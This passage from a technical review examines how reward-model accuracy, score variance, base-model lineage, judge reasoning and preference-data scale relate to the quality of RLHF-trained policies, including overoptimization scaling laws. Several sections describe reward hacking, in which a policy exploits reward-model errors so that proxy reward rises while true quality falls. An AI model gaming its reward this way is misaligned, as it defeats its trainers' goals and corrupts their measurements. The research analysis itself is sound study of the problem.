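Reward variance only partly explains this. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For completeness, it gave lower but more variable rewards, and for factuality, it gave less variable ones. The relevance and factuality models could also give only a fixed bonus or a fixed penalty, so the difference between the two never changed. These comparisons also describe rewards over the course of training, whereas the theorem is about how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt.

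Chen and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation. But they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had merely memorized its training examples would not have scored highest. The most accurate reward model could still have learned patterns that hold for the dataset's answers but not for the policy's, like the mismatch Lu and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues leave tests of this kind of overfitting to future work.

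The evidence is weaker still because the judges were only about as accurate as the best reward models under test, at 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. Random judge errors would make differences between policies harder to detect but wouldn't reverse them on average. If the judges had learned from the same data as the most accurate reward models, they would probably share some of those models' errors and favour the policies trained with them, which is the opposite of what happened. So the choice of judge doesn't readily explain the result.

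Chance may explain more. Chen and colleagues used one random seed and picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, so another will often win by luck. If each task had ten reward models that trained equally good policies, and the nine comparisons were independent, the most accurate model would lose all nine about 39% of the time. Their surface plots show a broader pattern than the nine winners do, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of that pattern would appear again.

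### Longer runs and best-of-N

Accuracy matters more as training continues. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward directly, and it sometimes fell. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. It was most common with reward models that ranked UltraFeedback's responses well but the policy's own responses poorly. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A less accurate reward model that separates responses well may therefore be better for a team that stops after a few epochs, but its errors do more harm the longer training runs.

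For best-of-N sampling, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. It ranks the policy's $N$ responses correctly, so it always selects the one with the highest gold reward, regardless of the size of the gaps between its scores. This may be one reason why the best-of-N gains measured by Ivison and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues overstated the gains from training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-N results, while results after RLHF also depend on whether the reward model and policy come from the same model family.

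### Optimizers that rescale the scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which removes their scale. In principle, this should undo the shrinking that made training with the perfectly accurate reward model slow in the Pythia experiments, apart from the effect of a small constant that most implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

Razin and colleagues didn't run that test. Their GRPO experiments used only the public reward models, and the same reward model still did best for Pythia and for Llama Instruct. For the fine-tuned Llama policy, RM-Tulu no longer led, and the four reward models became statistically indistinguishable. These runs appear to have sampled only two responses per prompt. With a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response a fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, so the advantages depend only on the order of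 the scores, not the gap between them. Yet RM-Gemma, the least accurate on the policy's own responses, did about as well as the others on the fine-tuned Llama policy, so on-policy accuracy doesn't explain the results either.

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO reduces the effect of reward variance on the size of the update but doesn't remove it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, it would be proportional to the variance. Other things being equal, when one response in eight passes, the update is about 66% as large as when half of them pass. Without the division, it would be about 44% as large.

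When the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards is small, GRPO's division by it enlarges the gaps between scores, whether they reflect real differences in quality or mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with a learned reward model.

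*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu et al., 2025) tests a way to raise the reward variance directly. Before each GRPO update, the method spreads the scores of a group of responses as widely as the permitted range allows, without changing their average or reversing the order of any two. With four equally likely responses and a range from −1 to 1, scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 become 1, 1, −0.8 and −1. On a Pythia model trained with two reward models, this raised the gold reward faster than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four runs.

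Yang and colleagues take this as support for the variance theory, but GRPO's division cancels any uniform stretching of the scores, so only the change in their relative spacing remains. In the example, GRPO's advantages go from 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39 to about 1.00, 1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, so the two middle responses get much more weight and the top two become tied. The improvement may therefore come from treating responses as simply good or bad, which discards some of the ranking that accuracy measures.

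## Which measurements of a reward model predict the policy it trains?

Before training a policy, a team often has little except accuracy to help it choose a reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the resulting policy's quality. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against every reward model, both with PPO and by choosing the best of 1,280 responses.

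*Policy regret* is the gold reward a policy loses by training on a proxy instead of on the gold reward itself. Wen and colleagues estimate it from the ratio

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from the same training run with different rewards. If training on the gold reward adds 2 points and training on the proxy adds 1.5, the ratio is 0.75 and the policy has lost a quarter of the available gain.

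The Spearman rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The PPO figure is also unstable. Both the PPO experiment and a separate comparison of KL penalties include runs without a penalty, and in the second set of these runs the same ten reward models gave a correlation of only 0.48. Differences of 0.1 in correlation between accuracy tests may therefore mean little.

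### Which prompts and responses to test on

Testing reward models on the kind of prompt they would be used for better predicted their best-of-N results. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on math, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, math accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with math results, less than safety accuracy did, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the responses to others. But the correlation between accuracy and PPO results did weaken steadily as Wen and colleagues reworded more of the test prompts.

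Testing on the policy's own responses raised the PPO correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered the best-of-N correlation from 0.75 to 0.64. This is a smaller effect than one might expect from the 40% disagreement Lu and colleagues found on such responses. The quality of the responses made more difference. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one, while those for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one. This makes sense because PPO pushed the policy further, so most of its responses were good.

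Accuracy also says nothing about what kind of errors a reward model makes. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the formulas in Wen and colleagues reduce to a simple relation between accuracy $a$ and the share $d$ of a rise in proxy reward that is also a rise in gold reward:

$$d=\sin^2\!\big(180^\circ\,(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

About 10% of the rise is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and 90% at 90%. Some of the best-of-N results were far from this curve. With one gold reward model, the gold reward hardly fell as selection grew stronger, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy. The errors can't all have been independent noise, even though the researchers varied the reward models only by flipping labels at random.

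### Reward models from another branch of the family

*RewardBench 2* compared 17 reward models in PPO runs. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores about 25. The starting policy was the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table also shows results for choosing the best of 16 responses from that policy, on a different set of tests.

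| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Eight of the nine reward models in the first row scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and their policies scored within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight produced the best policy. The ninth reward model scored 49.8, and its policy scored 60.2.

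The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting point. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Mismatched prompts can't fully explain the small gains, because one of the three reward models was trained on the same preference data as most of those in the first row. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

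These three also had the strongest best-of-16 results of the 17, so they could judge the starting policy's responses well. Their trouble must have come from something that matters in training but not in selection. They may have misjudged the responses the policy moved toward, or scored its likely responses too close together (low reward variance). *RewardBench 2* also reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which could have pulled the policy toward text typical of another model.

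The reward model and the policy don't always need to share a base model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on Gemma produced the largest average gain for a Pythia policy, although the two families are unrelated. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from one starting policy and three reward models, but the gap of at least 3 points is large compared with the 1.2-point spread in the first row.

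Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven tests. The benchmark and best-of-16 sampling are nearly the same task, since both require the reward model to pick a good response from a small set.

### When a wrong score does no harm

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues worked out which errors slow training. In the simple policy from the previous section, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score, so an error matters only if it changes which responses gain probability.

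| Response | Error in its score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any except the best | The wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually benign |
| One the policy almost never writes | Any | Benign |
| Mediocre, and likelier than the best | Too low | Can be beneficial |
| Bad, and likelier than the best | Above the average but below the best response's score | Harmful, because training can stall |
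| Bad | Above the best response's score | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |

Training lowers the probability of a response that scores below the average, and how far below hardly matters. Reward errors on rare responses are harmless because the rate at which a response's probability changes is multiplied by that probability, which is near zero. This is guaranteed only for a limited training time, and the longer the run, the rarer the response has to be.

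The beneficial case is the one from the previous section, in which training stalls around a mediocre response. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The mediocre response comes to dominate, and the average climbs toward 0.8. By then the mediocre response has almost no advantage over the average, and the best one has become so rare that its advantage of 0.2 has little effect.

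Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average starts at −0.9, the best response's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre one's falls. The policy heads straight for the best response. (The theorem assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others. If the two are similar, learning the mediocre one may help.)

Shang and colleagues found the same stall in language models, using prompts with two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each could teach the policy only the easy one. Giving credit only for satisfying both taught it both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, so removing credit for mediocre responses is risky when good ones are rare.

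### Harm-aware accuracy

This analysis suggests a more forgiving measure. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts a pair as right if the rejected response $y_r$ scores below the chosen one $y_c$ or below the policy's average:

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\{\,r(x,y_c),\ \bar r(x)\,\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the starting policy. If that average is 0.5, a reward model that gives the rejected response 0.3 and the chosen one 0.2 gets no penalty, since neither response would gain probability. It still gets one for giving the rejected response 0.7. The measure can forgive too much, however. If the chosen response was the excellent one that the policy needed to learn, scoring it below average is a serious error, and a preference label doesn't show how good the chosen response is.

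Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, running RLOO three times for each combination. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and the reward model that scored highest on it usually produced a gain closer to the best available. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. When the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2's questions instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative and the top-scoring reward model produced a gain well short of the best available.

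These runs made only two passes over about 10,000 prompts. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy matters more as training continues, so longer runs might have shown stronger correlations.

### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons and then name the better response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that these models often choose the right response for a bad reason. In their illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the model correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives the reply's bullet points as its reason.

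To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. The *fidelity score* is the share of pairs on which the judge gives both the right verdict and a matching reason. On 53 pairs that people also checked, Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 = 0.90).

Two judges with similar accuracy can train very different policies. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B chose the right response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on unsound reasoning, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. An 8B policy kept improving when trained against Qwen3-14B, but collapsed when trained against RRM-32B, even though its reward was still rising.

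Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the trained policy's average, while plain accuracy correlated at 0.366. They don't report the number of judges, but their published scores are consistent with seven. Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the fidelity score correlates at 0.90 and accuracy at 0.81, and six judges are far too few to establish that difference.

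A better test changes the judge's reasons and little else. Lai and colleagues trained pairs of judges on the same data, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. The judges in each pair differed by less than 1 point in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the policies trained by the judges with better reasons averaged 2.1 points higher with 8B judges and 2.3 with 14B judges.

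### How many reward models lie behind each correlation?

A correlation between reward-model scores and policy quality has only as many data points as there are reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test how well reward models match individual users' preferences. They describe the benchmark's correlation with the performance of trained policies as strong, but the Spearman correlation is 0.37 over six reward models and a single 0.5B policy. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect the roughly 1,000 questions in each category, not the small number of reward models.

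The table gives approximate 95% intervals that treat each set of reward models as a random sample. The four PPO correlations for *RewardBench 2* come from its published scores.

| Study and measure | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| The same, Tülu-based with matching prompts | PPO | 12 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
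| The same, without flipped labels | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| The same, all reward models | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| The same, all without flipped labels | PPO | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Shang and colleagues, harm-aware accuracy | RLOO | 13 | Below 0.4 | −0.19 to 0.78 at 0.4 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity score | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
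| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

In one set of PPO runs, the correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the performance of the policies they train ranges from 0.88 to −0.72, depending on which reward models are included. It is high when the three that the researchers deliberately spoiled are included, since the benchmark easily separates terrible reward models from decent ones. It becomes negative when those three are left out and the Llama-based ones are kept, because the highest scorers then come from the wrong branch.

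This removes most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Wen and colleagues' reward models shared a base model and differed in how many labels were wrong, which accuracy measures well. Shang and colleagues' 13 reward models had different base models and training data, and their negative correlations on RewardBench 2's questions agree with the −0.72. Wen and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect with best-of-N, where accuracy was a much weaker predictor for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for those of different sizes trained on the same data.

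### What to measure before training

The evidence best supports using a public benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N. For policy training, a benchmark can rule out a very poor reward model, but the results from the nine Tülu-based reward models don't support preferring a score of 68 to a score of 50.

A team can easily check whether a reward model shares the policy's base model and was trained on similar prompts. The evidence that these matter comes from five PPO runs with one starting policy, but the differences were large. If the best-scoring public reward model was built on a different base model, *RewardBench 2* recommends applying its training recipe to the team's own model instead of using it directly.

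Next, the team can measure accuracy on its own training prompts. Shang and colleagues used 500 prompts, labeled by their gold reward model. Comparing several responses to each prompt makes accuracy slightly more predictive. However, Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit under PPO when they fixed the number of comparisons annotators had to make.

Sampling ten responses to each of those 500 prompts gives 5,000 responses for each candidate reward model to score. That is enough to calculate both harm-aware accuracy and reward variance, and takes far less compute than a training run. The evidence for these two measurements is thinner, and neither reliably picks the best of several decent reward models. A team using a judge that writes out its reasons can also have a stronger model check a sample of them. The correlation for that check is the highest in the table, but it comes from about seven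 judges and one starting policy. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of those judges to pass a similar check.

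## How much do more preference data and larger reward models help?

A team that can't find a good enough reward model can train its own and improve it by collecting more comparisons or starting from a larger language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did the founding study of how much each helps, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO.

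As optimization went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Two formulas describe the gold reward, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in average gold reward over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Gao and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient in the training objective.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats of KL), and it still held at $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

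### Where the gold reward peaks

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, as its score.) The RL curve has slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so it peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$. The table uses illustrative values to show what happens if $\alpha = 1$ and a better reward model halves $\beta$.

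| Method | $\beta$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.1 | 5.0 | 25 | 2.50 |
| RL | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| RL | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the best-of-N peak, but a team may not be able to reach the new peak. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so reaching the new peak at 25 nats would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. If the team stays at $N = 1{,}000$, the better reward model raises its gain from 1.25 to 1.84. That increase of 0.59 is less than half the increase at the peak.

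In these formulas, a better reward model and more optimization are complements. Starting from the first row of the table, halving $\beta$ alone adds 0.625 to the gold reward, and doubling $d$ alone removes the whole gain of 1.25, but doing both adds 1.25. The combined change therefore exceeds the sum of the separate changes by $1.25 - 0.625 + 1.25 = 1.875$.

As reward models got larger, $\beta$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ was almost the same at every size, so a larger reward model mainly let the policy move further before its gold reward fell.

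More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeated training on the same comparisons didn't help much. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need fewer comparisons to do noticeably better than guessing, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other findings at OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

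They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, whether the low loss comes from a larger model or more data. If this is right, a team can lower the loss by whichever method is cheaper.

A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy from the same reward model, much as Hou and colleagues later found with a 200B policy. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The pattern was similar with both a 12-million-parameter and a 3B reward model. In these experiments, the safe amount of optimization depended on the reward model and hardly at all on the policy, although two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

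The formula for RL also gives a prediction about retraining the reward model in rounds. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, $k$ rounds that each cover a distance $d/k$ give

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one. This is surely too optimistic, because Wolf and colleagues saw gains diminish after the third round, and later policies have fewer mistakes left to correct.

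### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps favouring length when the policy's answers are already too long. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward but never goes down.

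A more recent case comes from the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues. They trained a 4B policy against a 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions can be compared.)

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tested each at seven strengths of KL penalty. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass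 over the data.

The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is much stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Model size affected overoptimization more in these DPO experiments than policy size did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, and the 6.9B model was less prone to it. The two results are compatible because DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

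### A joint law for comparisons and KL divergence

Gao and colleagues' formulas don't include the number of comparisons, $M$. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that does, in which the achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the team allows.

They derived the law from a simplified model of the problem. A large number of possible responses each have a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$, and the policy has to choose an admissible one. Whoever picks the $M$ pairs to compare knows neither the prompt nor the rewards. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its responses are average. The trained policy can use the labels in any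 way it likes, as long as it stays within the budget. Aouad and colleagues proved that its gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

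The part with $K$ comes from a standard inequality in information theory. Write $R$ for the reward of the chosen response, $\mu$ for the average reward, $\pi$ for the trained policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting one. For any $t > 0$,

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2.$$

Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

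A policy can come close to this limit. With $M$ comparisons, a team can completely rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair, and the policy can then pick the best admissible one. For large budgets, this gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though a reliable ranking then takes more comparisons.

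### When the binding input switches

Apart from the square root, this is a fixed-proportions production function with inputs $\log M$ and $K$. The table shows the upper limit, simplified to $\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$, in standard deviations of gold reward.

| Comparisons | $\log M$ | $K = 6$ | $K = 9$ | $K = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
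| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.90 |

Suppose a team has 3,000 comparisons and a KL budget of 6 nats. The KL budget sets the limit at 3.46, so ten times as many comparisons would add nothing. Raising the budget to 9 nats lifts the limit to 4.00, but the number of comparisons is now the constraint, so going to 12 nats would add nothing. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit at 9 nats rises to 4.24, and the KL budget is the constraint again.

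The two constraints differ greatly in how hard they are to relax. A team needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to use one more nat, and 20 times as many to use three more. When data is the binding constraint, doubling the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 60,000 raises the limit by only about 3%.

The law also suggests another explanation for the plateau that Lu and colleagues found between 5,000 and 100,000 comparisons. If the amount of data had been the limiting factor, a twentyfold increase would have raised the gain over the starting policy by about 16%, which a grader using a ten-point scale could easily miss. The extra data would have added nothing if their short PPO runs made KL divergence the limiting factor.

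In this law, a larger budget never lowers the gold reward, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward eventually falls. The budget $K$ is only a maximum, so the policy need not use all of it. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, so untested responses get an average score and optimization does not favor them. A trained reward model may score such responses highly, and the policy then uses the whole budget to reach them. The law therefore gives the best gain possible with $M$ comparisons. A team optimizing against one imperfect reward model, as in the falling curve, reaches the law's flat limit only if it stops near the peak.

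### How well the evidence supports the joint law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They took 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each and increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they found the value of $N$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. They then fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to those peaks.

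The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation at all three sizes with noiseless labels, and about 95% or 96% with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them. Replacing best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective gave similar results. None of the experiments trained a policy or used human labels.

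These fits show clearly that the gain grows very slowly with data. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in $M$ accounted for only 57% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are almost perfectly correlated from 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($r^2 = 0.998$), so either will fit nearly as well as the other. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, however, the square root predicted significantly better.

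The minimum itself is untested, because choosing the best $N$ for each proxy removes the KL budget as a constraint and the experiment then measures only the $\log M$ side. A smooth function in which the two inputs partly replace each other could fit the same points. The theory also doesn't determine where the constraint switches from the KL budget to the data. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the switch could happen anywhere between about 6 and 13 nats, or roughly 1,500 to 800,000 responses per prompt in best-of-N sampling.

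The experiment also differs from the theory in how the labels help. In the theory, the policy benefits by choosing among responses that appear in the comparisons. In the experiment, none of the proxy's comparisons came from the test prompts, so the proxy could help only by generalizing from other prompts. The theory represents generalization only through $p$, a single number for how much the prompts' admissible responses overlap. The close fit therefore supports the shape of the law more than the theory's explanation for it.

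### Forum votes, curated labels and larger models

Studies with much more data have mostly tested the reward model instead of the policy. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, using users' votes as labels. More data steadily lowered loss at every size on pairs where the worse answer contained a planted error or wandered off the topic. On questions with checkable answers, the 72B model kept improving, the 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help at any size.

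Style explains part of this last result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, it relied less on length, but annotators on some of the subjective tests still favoured long or heavily formatted answers. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72B model usually scored higher than the 7B one, but more data still made no difference.

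They also fine-tuned the models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum training. The table gives the models' style-adjusted accuracy, in percent, on votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B with forum training | 72B | 72B with forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 comparisons | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
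| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

From the weakest combination to the strongest, accuracy rises by only 5.6 points, for ten times the parameters, over a hundred times the labelled data and 15 million forum pairs. The same upgrades raised accuracy on a set of math problems from 70.7% to 86.2%. Forum training and labelled comparisons look like substitutes, since forum training added 1.6 points to the 7B model with the smallest dataset and 0.6 with the largest. Model size and labelled data come closer to simply adding up. (The three datasets also differ in more than size.)

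Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the quality of preference labels can matter more than their number. They gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million, using human annotators, language models and earlier reward models to check the labels. In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on a model trained on a small seed set. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open reward model, a 70B model.

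Their finished models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B, so the gain per doubling in size shrank as the models grew. An 8B model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the same data averaged 85.8, so changing the base model helped far more than going from 4B to 8B.

Curation by language models alone added 0.1 points to the benchmark average, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate test, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair and tools such as search engines. Some of the apparent noise in preference data is therefore error that guidelines and tools can remove.

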